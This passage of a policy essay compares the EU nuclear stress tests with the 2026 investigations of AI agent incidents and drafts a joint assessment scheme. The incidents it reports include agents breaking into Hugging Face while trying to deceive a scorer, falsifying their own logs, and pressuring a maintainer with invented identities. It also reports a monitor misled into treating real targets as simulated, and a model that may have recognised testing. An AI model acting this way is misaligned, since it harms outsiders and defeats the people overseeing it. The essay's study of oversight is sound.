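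ENSREG reported in 2018 that all participating countries had such programmes for their nuclear power plants, and found no major deficiencies in how they regulated or carried them out. Programmes for research reactors were less systematic. The Council of the EU adopted conclusions on the review in March 2019, and ENSREG published a first report on countries' progress in November 2021.

This partly answered critics who had complained that the stress test ignored ageing, although reviewers examined programmes, not the ageing parts themselves. EDF later found stress corrosion cracks in pipes connected to the cooling circuits of some French reactors. These pipes were not among the component groups chosen for the review. WENRA then issued recommendations on the problem, and ENSREG agreed to hold a workshop on methods for finding such defects. Regulators need to respond to new discoveries in this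 way between topical reviews, because the reviews are six years apart and the next one may cover a different topic.

In November 2020, ENSREG chose fire protection as the second topic from a list WENRA had prepared. According to a report published by the Council of the EU, it did so because fire is a significant risk, operators have extensive experience of it, and practical improvements are possible. The review covered a wide range of nuclear installations, including power plants. Countries were to write their assessments in 2022 and 2023 before experts reviewed them.

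In November 2023, as the desk review began, ENSREG's chair acknowledged that a lack of experts had reduced the review's scope for some installations (Žiaková (2023), in *Statement by Ms. Marta Žiaková, Chairperson of ENSREG*). The stress test's Board had warned in 2012 that regulators could not often spare as many people as that exercise had used. Regulators can therefore be legally required to hold a review on a fixed cycle without having enough people to carry it out.

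Countries outside the original 17 have also used the stress test. Belarus assessed its new plant between 2016 and 2018, and ENSREG completed the first phase of its follow-up review before the plant began commercial operation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant*. ENSREG's *Documents* page lists a peer review of Armenia's 2025 action plan among the papers for its March 2026 meeting.

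### How much the stress test caused

Every EU country with operating reactors took part in the stress test, so no similar EU country can serve as a comparison. The dates of orders and earlier programmes partly show which plant changes resulted from the test.

Some improvements had older origins. The Commission found that many plants still lacked measures that countries had agreed on after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. ENSREG noted that several countries had completed or started major safety programmes before Fukushima. Filtered vents are one example. According to extracts from a Commission document in NS Energy, Hungary, Slovakia and Ukraine had no plans for filtered vents in 2012, five other countries were considering, studying or planning them, and the rest already had them. Vents that operators had installed years earlier were not a result of the stress tests.

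The stress tests could still speed up work that was already planned. The Czech Republic shortened the timetable for some existing measures after Fukushima, but later overran its plan. In France, ASN issued an order setting a final date for flood protection work that had begun after the Le Blayais flood more than a decade earlier. EDF would presumably have finished that work eventually without the order, but it is impossible to say when.

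The effect of the European test is also hard to separate from the effect of the accident. France's prime minister asked for a safety assessment on 23 March 2011, the day before the European Council met. ASN ordered the French assessments on 5 May, before ENSREG and the Commission had agreed on the European specifications. So France would almost certainly have examined its reactors anyway, and the accident alone might have led ASN to require a hardened core. But ASN was already using WENRA's draft method, so European cooperation influenced even the national response.

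Periodic safety reviews would probably have produced some of the same changes, since they could have exposed an outdated flood level or a design earthquake that was too weak. They would have been less likely to lead to a new protected generator at every French reactor within a decade. ASN wanted plants to be prepared for extreme accidents, however improbable they seemed, and it ordered the generators for the whole fleet at once instead of waiting for each reactor's next review. The generators are the strongest French evidence that the response to Fukushima caused a large change, but they do not show how much the European part of that response added.

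The peer review's influence is easiest to trace where it disagreed with a regulator. Reviewers urged ASN to use probabilistic methods for earthquakes. In January 2014, ASN required the hardened core to withstand shaking 50% stronger than the existing design earthquake, and also the shaking expected at the site once in 20,000 years. ASN cited the second requirement as its response to the reviewers. It adopted only part of their advice, keeping its mainly deterministic method for the ordinary design basis. After reviewers questioned its approach to floods, ASN also arranged a comparison in 2014–15 of European methods for estimating hazards. Reviewers also suggested updating the French rule on earthquake sensors, which dated from 1984. ASN examined EDF's equipment and decided that the rule could stay unchanged.

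## How the AI incidents of 2026 were investigated

The AI incidents of summer 2026 received far fewer checks than Europe's reactors did in the stress test. Two AI companies and a British government institute reported that AI agents had acted without permission against real organisations. (An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can work through a long task without a person approving each step.) Each of the three investigated itself first, and outside reviewers saw only what it agreed to show them.

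All the incidents happened while testers were measuring how well agents could solve hacking exercises. The testers had switched off some of the safeguards that the released products have, because they wanted to see the most the models could do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement before disclosing on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was responsible.

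In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI describes how the two companies made the connection. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection the next day. This part of the account is well supported because two companies with different interests held matching records.

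OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software repository. The company took the repository offline, made repairs and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day.

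OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates support Axios' harsher wording. As with TEPCO's higher tsunami estimate, the company had the information before the accident, but nobody with the power to stop the activity treated it as a reason to do so.

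### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research carried out the more independent check. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July.

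For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The reviewers pointed out that this selection was incomplete, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the reviewers had already seen. To test whether the new set was complete, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

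About 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. This corrected the common explanation, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, that they were looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Locking away the answers would therefore not have removed their motive.

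The reviewers could not question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR warns that these agents made errors that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and that other errors probably remain. Unlike the equipment in a nuclear plant, the agents under investigation could also falsify their own records. They did so in about 7% of the transcripts, though apparently only as small experiments.

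The agreement left out the questions a regulator would probably ask first: whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate, how far the intrusion went, how well the company had investigated it, and whether its planned repairs would work. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The history of missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI alone. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that it is complete.

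OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it considered, while editing, that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stands by its findings. In the 2012 peer review, by contrast, a national regulator could comment on the draft about its country, but the visiting team decided the final text.

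### Anthropic's search and the incident it missed

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

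Anthropic had stopped all its hacking evaluations on the first day of the search. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations. It could reach only two of the three at first, and neither had noticed anything. They might never have found out if Anthropic had not searched its records. As after Fukushima, an accident at one operator had prompted another to examine itself, although this time no authority had asked it to.

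In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a set they had missed in their earlier search. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Preparing for the outside review therefore improved the evidence before METR had examined anything.

Anthropic described the gap in a later assessment and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. It was broad, but it relied on a Claude model to judge other Claude models. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitoring tools, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated. The large scan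 did catch that incident, but reviewers using different tools might find cases that it missed.

The company also withdrew part of its July explanation within weeks, though its account of the events in the first three incidents has largely held up. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. For the later assessment, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the targets were real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

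METR has much better terms at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the parties can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may give it confidential information. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation. Irregular is conducting its own investigation.

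### The UK institute's own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise that AISI conducted with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, who refused the code.

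AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, from a single run, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included at least one such action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). These rates do not indicate how the models behave in ordinary use, because some of the instructions contained errors that led agents to believe they could not solve the task by permitted means, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

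The report acknowledges AISI's own part. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents what they must not do online. Its general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned action, because nobody had built real-time monitoring for the exercise. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. They then worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users concerned.

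AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also argued that detection after the fact would not be enough (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

In this incident, the government's expert body was in the position of an operator. It designed and ran the test, made the mistakes and then wrote the report. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, whose government runs the institute, gave The Indian Express a favourable summary, saying that the actions had failed and that AISI "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI itself reports that some actions had limited real-world effects and that, in several cases, only human vigilance had prevented worse. When it published its report, it was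 still settling the scope of an independent review with METR. Anthropic, whose model was responsible for most of the actions, announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was also analysing the incident.

The time each organisation took to notice its own agents' actions varied widely:

| Incident | Unsanctioned access or action | The organisation running the test noticed | Delay |
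|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in (OpenAI) | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | About three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | About seven months |
| AISI's tests | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

AISI was the quickest, but it had by far the fewest runs to watch. Out-Law reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a publicity stunt to show off the new models' power. The evidence from Hugging Face and GitHub makes that implausible for two of the cases, since neither company had built the models. For Anthropic's incidents, the public has less evidence until METR or the affected organisations publish their own accounts.

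METR was, or was meant to be, the outside reviewer in all three cases, whereas ENSREG could draw on experts from many countries. METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and there is no second team to notice if it misjudges something.

### The network of AI institutes

Governments have a body through which their AI institutes could work together. They set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. After a meeting in San Diego in late 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The release from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement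 and evaluations driven forward*, presents the new name as a renewed focus on the science of measurement and does not include investigating accidents in that description.

The members completed their first joint guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test other companies' models. Among other things, it asks them to:

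- define what they want to measure, and why, before they start
- begin with small trial runs
- keep complete logs of what the model received, produced and did, with the model version and settings
- record whether safeguards were on or off, and justify the choice
- disable internet access where it is not essential, and isolate the test environment carefully
- read transcripts for unexpected behaviour, and check automatic scanners against human judgement

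The request for complete logs would help an investigator most. Anthropic could search months of old tests only because it had kept the transcripts. The advice on internet access would have helped less. It appears in a passage about models that cheat, for example by looking up answers, and is mainly meant to keep scores valid rather than to protect outsiders. AISI could have followed it and still had its incident, because it thought agents needed internet access to download their tools. Anthropic believed there was no connection to disable.

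The guidance also excludes tests of agents, on the grounds that they raise further problems, such as how to configure the isolated environment. It refers readers to other publications instead. All the summer's incidents involved agents. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

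Unlike WENRA's levels, the AI guidance uses "should" rather than "shall", and most of the institutes behind it cannot impose rules on companies. The guidance also has no procedure for what to do after an accident, such as whom to notify, which records to secure or who investigates.

### What the law required companies to report

Some governments had already made incident reporting compulsory. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines how these requirements worked in practice. OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation of such an incident or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. California officials said the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

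In one attack, hundreds of AI agents spent days inside another company's systems. The public learnt of the summer's incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. Voluntary disclosure worked better than a sceptic might have expected, but it only reveals the cases that someone notices and chooses to publish. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst or at least review the findings.

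GovAI makes seven recommendations to lawmakers. The cases of 2026 illustrate the need for each of them:

| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | OpenAI found agents in control of an internal system on 5 July, before they attacked Hugging Face |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | The model mainly responsible for the break-in was never meant for release |
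| Require independent investigation of serious cases | METR could examine only the questions OpenAI had agreed to |
| Make it easier to identify whose agent acted | Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before it learnt whose agents were responsible |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Most of the transcripts METR read lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | METR feared that criticism would deter companies from inviting investigators |
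| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI's planned repairs were outside METR's review |

Near misses are probably the most valuable addition, because a report on 5 July might have led someone outside OpenAI to ask why the evaluations were about to resume. They are also the hardest to define. Agents in training try forbidden routes all the time, and a duty to report every attempt would overwhelm an authority with trivial cases. A company could also use legal protection for candid reports to escape the consequences of negligence. GovAI proposes only a pilot, which seems sensible.

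The recommendations on data and repairs are addressed to AI model developers. AISI is not a developer, but agents in its test also acted against real people. Lawmakers who follow the proposals would need to decide separately whether government institutes and private testers such as Irregular must report their own incidents, and to whom.

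## Running a joint assessment after an AI incident

Each investigation in 2026 dealt with a single organisation. In the European stress test, every operator had to answer the same questions, including those whose plants had never had an accident. AI institutes could ask the same of every large developer after one of them has had a serious incident. They could follow the European sequence in eight steps:

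| Step | Main choice | Sign that the step is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Political mandate | Wait for governments to ask, or start without them | Governments are still arguing about the subject when developers should be starting work |
| Common specification | One narrow subject, or every serious risk | Developers use the same term for different things |
| Developer's self-assessment | Analysis on paper, or live drills | Developers call their safeguards "sufficient" and give no figures |
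| Institute's review | Read the developer's evidence, or repeat its tests | The institute asks for records and does not get them |
| Peer review across countries | Reviewers from institutes, or from rival companies | The same few people review everyone, or developers keep out critics |
| Publication | Publish everything, or keep part confidential | Readers cannot tell which claims an outsider has checked |
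| Action plan | Deadlines from the developer, or from the institute | Developers count finished studies as finished repairs |
| Revised common levels | Revise quickly, or wait until the incident is better understood | Countries adopt the wording, but nobody tests whether developers meet it |

### The choices at each step

A request from heads of government is awkward for a developer to refuse and gives everyone a deadline, but institutes might wait a long time for such a request. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's monthly summary, reports that President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" in September 2026. It seems better for institutes to start on the method while they wait. WENRA already had a task force when the European Council made its request, and sent out a draft specification within a month.

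The institutes would also have to agree on what triggers an assessment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In October 2026, three US agencies defined a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight, without an operator or attacker directing it. This definition, described in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, fits the incidents of the summer but is too broad to serve as a trigger, since OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases of agents overstepping their bounds. A workable trigger might be a control incident in which an agent entered an outsider's systems or tried to deceive someone outside the test.

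The specification could cover both agents that exceed their instructions and people who misuse a model. Misuse is a serious problem. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that four widely used AI platforms produced attack plans for government investigators. A combined assessment would leave fewer gaps, but the two problems need different tests and experts. An assessment of agents alone could finish sooner, but someone would still need to test real models for misuse. Institutes should not repeat the mistake of Europe's security group, which examined no individual plants.

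Developers know their own systems best, so they should write the first assessment. Analysis on paper takes little effort and can cover events too dangerous to stage. Drills give better evidence of how people react. For example, a manager could order staff to stop every running agent on a Sunday night and time how long they take. Developers should therefore use drills to test how well staff detect and stop agents, and analysis on paper for most of the rest.

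If an institute has the model and the records, it can check these answers by restarting an agent partway through a recorded run, as Anthropic did. This is an advantage over a reactor regulator, which cannot flood a plant to check an operator's figures. Rerunning the agent takes more staff and computing power than reading the answers. According to AISI's summary, the French institute advises evaluators with limited resources to work out first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

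Reviewers from rival companies would understand the technology, but they would learn a competitor's secrets and might gain from delaying its products. Staff from other institutes have fewer conflicts of interest but probably less inside knowledge. Institutes could lead the teams and borrow company engineers as advisers who would not vote on the conclusions.

Either the developer or the institute can set the dates in the action plan. The developer can set realistic dates because it knows the engineering, but the institute has less reason to postpone awkward work. Either way, temporary measures should come first, as with the French generators. For example, a company can disconnect a test from the internet today and build better monitoring over the following months.

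After an incident, institutes should publish provisional common levels with a fixed date for revising them. Waiting would give the institutes better evidence, but ENSREG's reviewers expected that fully understanding the Fukushima accident might take a decade, and AI developers would release many new models in that time.

### A draft specification

WENRA required operators to assume that their defences failed one after another, however unlikely this was. AISI reached a similar principle after its own incident: test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected (AISI (2026), in its analysis of what went wrong). The defences in question are containment, which separates an agent from outside systems; monitoring, which lets people or software notice and stop it; and refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful actions. An illustrative specification could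 read as follows:

1. The developer shall assess every agent that it trains, tests, uses or sells and that can run code or reach a network, as it stood on a date common to all developers. It shall assume the least protected configuration that its own rules allow.
2. It shall assume that an agent pursues its task by an unauthorised route, against a person or system outside the company, and that other copies do the same. It shall not exclude this event as improbable.
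3. It shall then assume the following losses, adding each to those before it:
   - Containment fails, and the agents reach the internet.
   - Monitoring fails. No alert arrives or nobody acts on it, and the automatic stop does not work.
   - Refusal training fails, and the agents continue despite evidence that they are harming real people.
4. After each loss, it shall state:
   - what still limits the harm, such as expiring passwords, spending limits or a fixed end to the run
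   - how long it would take before an agent affected an outsider, before the harm became hard to reverse, and before staff could stop every copy
   - who would notice (a named member of staff, an outsider or nobody) and how they would reach someone with the power to stop the agents
5. It shall identify cliff edges, where slightly more time, access or copies would greatly increase the harm.
6. It shall identify any single fault, such as a stolen administrator password, that could defeat several safeguards at once.
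7. It shall mark every figure as measured in a drill, confirmed by an outsider or estimated, and keep the records behind it.
8. It shall propose improvements with dates, and state what it will do in the meantime.

The draft has no pass mark. Institutes could add one for a single measure, such as a maximum time for stopping every copy of a model, which would make companies easier to compare than European plants were.

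### Applying the draft to AISI's test

AISI's July 2026 test is a convenient example because the institute and Anthropic have both published analyses of it. The table applies the draft to the most serious run, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

| Assumed loss | What still limited the harm | For how long | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment (AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose) | General security monitoring, the model's own restraint | Three days until the alarm, then about an hour | AISI's security team, from unusual data transfers |
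| Monitoring as well (the alarm never comes) | The model's restraint, the volunteer who maintained the software, the time limit | Until the session ended | The volunteer, who probably could not have told whose agent it was |
| Refusal training as well | The volunteer and the time limit | Until the session ended | The same volunteer |

The volunteer refused the code twice, and the session then ran out of time, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). If every safeguard had failed, AISI would have depended on a stranger's judgement and a time limit, and it controlled only the time limit.

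In Anthropic's experiments, the model rarely stopped the attack once it had begun. Researchers replayed the run and edited the model's notes to warn it that it might harm real people. If the warning came before the attack, the chance that the model would start it fell from 83% to 13%. After the attack had started, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%.

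The replays show a cliff edge in the model's behaviour. A check before each new stage of a task might help much more than a warning halfway through, and shorter runs would give staff more chances to check. The replays all came from one incident with one model, so institutes would need to repeat them with other incidents and models before making these checks a common safety level.

Other incidents provide figures for point 4. Fladgate reports that on 20 September an automated kill switch failed, and a model ran for over two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. Outsiders can take much longer to notice a problem. Agents tried to hack the website of Canada's national library and archives on 28 May and 9 June. The research lab Transluce reported this to the Canadian government on 28 September, almost 16 weeks after the later attempts, and could not say with confidence whose agents they were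 (Associated Press, *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety*, 2026). A developer that relies on outsiders to notice what its agents do should expect similar delays.

### Reviewers and weeks for six developers

The European workload allows a rough estimate for six developers and three topics: containment, monitoring and model behaviour. The figures are illustrative.

European reviewers asked about 118 written questions per report, so six reports would produce about 700. If each reviewer asked 29 questions, the upper European average, this would take 24 reviewers, or eight for each topic. For the visits, the same people could form three mixed teams, each with two reviewers per topic, a leader and someone to draft the report.

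| Stage | Europe, 2012 | AI exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 17 | 6 |
| Reviewers | 70–80 | 24 |
| Reading and written questions | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Joint hearings | 2 weeks, three reports a day | 2 weeks, one report a day |
| Visits | 3 weeks, 3–4 days per country | 4 weeks, two weeks per developer |
| Final report | About 4 weeks | 2 weeks |

If the topical teams reviewed one developer a day, each would have around 12 minutes per question, compared with less than three for the European team on severe accidents. The visits also need more time, since METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on a single incident.

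These stages add up to 11 weeks and 264 person-weeks, or between five and six person-years. If the institutes also allowed four weeks to agree on the specification, six for the developers' assessments and four for the institutes' reviews, the whole exercise would take 25 weeks, compared with about 13 months for the European stress tests.

The estimate is probably low, because reactor reviewers shared standards and vocabulary and did not have to read thousands of long transcripts. Twice as many questions would require 48 reviewers or a longer review. Even with 24 reviewers, each of the network's ten members would have to lend two or three experienced people for nearly three months, which could be hard for a small institute.

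### Arguments about the nuclear model

Some researchers reject nuclear regulation as a model for AI. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) argues that treating AI as an existential threat like nuclear weapons distorts the debate about regulation. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the comparison encourages false hopes of controlling who has it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, lists further objections: AI is digital and hard to detect, it changes quickly and unpredictably, private actors develop much of it, and experts disagree about its risks.

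Many of these objections concern weapons treaties and limits on who may possess a technology. A stress test needs neither, because reviewers question a company already known to have the technology. The objection that AI is general-purpose is harder to answer. A reactor has a short list of safety functions, and their failure causes much the same kind of harm everywhere. An AI model can do harm in many more ways, and an assessment of containment does not cover fraud or discrimination by its users. The European method therefore suits a limited class of accidents, such as agents escaping from a test, and would be a poor basis for regulating AI as a whole.

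The political scientist David Victor makes a good case for learning from nuclear power in the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). After Three Mile Island, American operators realised that one careless company could destroy public confidence in all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which experts from each company inspected the others' plants. Victor, who sits on its advisory board, credits it with separating learning about risks from punishment. He also warns that reviewers who do not know what to look for can be worse than having none. In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he added that the arrangement was informal and non-binding at first.

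The main difficulty is that companies regulate themselves partly because they fear the government will otherwise step in, and Victor himself thinks the US government may have lost the ability to do so credibly with AI. A club of large developers could also keep out competitors. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation.

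Other supporters emphasise the scale of a possible accident. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) puts AI development in the same "security-critical" class as civil nuclear power and aviation. It calls for compulsory incident reporting after a model's release, which would be too late for accidents during testing. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested an AI version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI version of the IAEA. A former safety lead at OpenAI has since called for "layers of redundancy" in releasing advanced models, according to *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated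 like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026).

The comparison is most convincing for how organisations deal with bad news. *Catastrophic Liability* cites research on Japan before Fukushima, where people could ignore "uncomfortable knowledge" while everyone followed formal procedures. The warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face break-in fit this pattern. Hatz concludes that nuclear history can help even where a policy does not transfer, because we can also learn from its failures.

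### Where the transfer is weakest

The greatest weakness of a joint assessment by AI institutes is that most of them have no legal authority to give developers orders, as European nuclear regulators could with operators. The American advocacy group ARI and other organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments extend only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026).

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department could do so only if there was a foreseeable danger that the model would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. A power to stop a model may be essential in an emergency, but European regulators improved nuclear plants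 mostly by requiring equipment and setting deadlines. An AI institute would probably need powers like these much more often than the power to stop a model.

Peer review would also work differently because few countries have leading developers. Victor points out that the United States and China dominate the field, and China does not belong to the institutes' network. If all six developers were American, the European ban on reviewing one's own country would exclude every American expert. The other institutes could criticise freely because none of their own companies would be under review, but the Americans would have less reason to share their files with them.

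The institutes could avoid part of this problem by organising the review by company rather than country. American experts could then review any developer with which they had no recent ties. The institutes could also apply the specification to their own test facilities, so that every member would have something under review. AISI's incident shows that this would be worth doing.

The European sequence is also slow compared with the release of new models. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, studied misuse from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran its tests in the spring. Google replied that the tests had used older models, according to Mediafax's *Avertisment în SUA* (2026). A developer could make the same objection after a 25-week assessment. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on arrangements that outlast a model, such as who can stop a run, which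 networks a test can reach and how long the company keeps its records. They would still have to retest model behaviour with each important release.

A new model does not necessarily resolve a finding about an older one, either. AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in the July test, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognized that they were being tested (XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026)). If they recognized the test, the improvement might disappear outside it.

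Institutes can measure how long a company takes to notice and stop an agent without waiting for standard hazard levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, states that AI has no "common measuring stick" like the hazard categories for nuclear facilities, and proposes that federal agencies publish hazard levels within six months. Engineers can calculate how fast nuclear fuel heats up, but the damage an agent can do in two hours depends on its abilities, its access and the number of copies, so developers should report these alongside each measured time. The results would show weak points within a company more reliably than they would rank companies.

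Publishing a full report lets outsiders check the conclusions, but it may help attackers or competitors. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details. A public report could include the timeline, the safeguards that failed and who noticed the incident, and a confidential annex could describe the exact weaknesses. Reviewers would need to see both documents and have the final say on the public text, within agreed rules on what to withhold.

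Rival AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already have an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, though it is unclear how they use it (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). Sharing such information with foreign institutes would take more trust. Hatz describes research on American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which found that countries could share complex safety technology only with close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

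### Present powers and new law

Institutes could begin most of the steps without legislation, but they could not make a reluctant developer complete them. Some jurisdictions, including the EU and California, already require certain incident reports, so how far institutes depend on developers' voluntary cooperation varies.

| Step | What institutes could do now | What needs new law in most countries |
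|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Agree on a trigger and prepare | Make participation compulsory |
| Specification | Write it and try it on their own tests | Oblige developers to answer it |
| Self-assessment | Invite developers, and publish who declined | Require reports of near misses and preservation of records |
| Institute's review | Test models under voluntary agreements | Demand access to models, records and staff |
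| Peer review | Exchange reviewers and train them together | Give foreign reviewers access to protected information |
| Publication | Publish what the agreements allow | Limit what a company can remove |
| Action plan | Publish promised repairs and their dates | Order repairs, or halt a system |
| Common levels | Agree on "shall" statements and rate one another's practice | Make the levels binding on developers |

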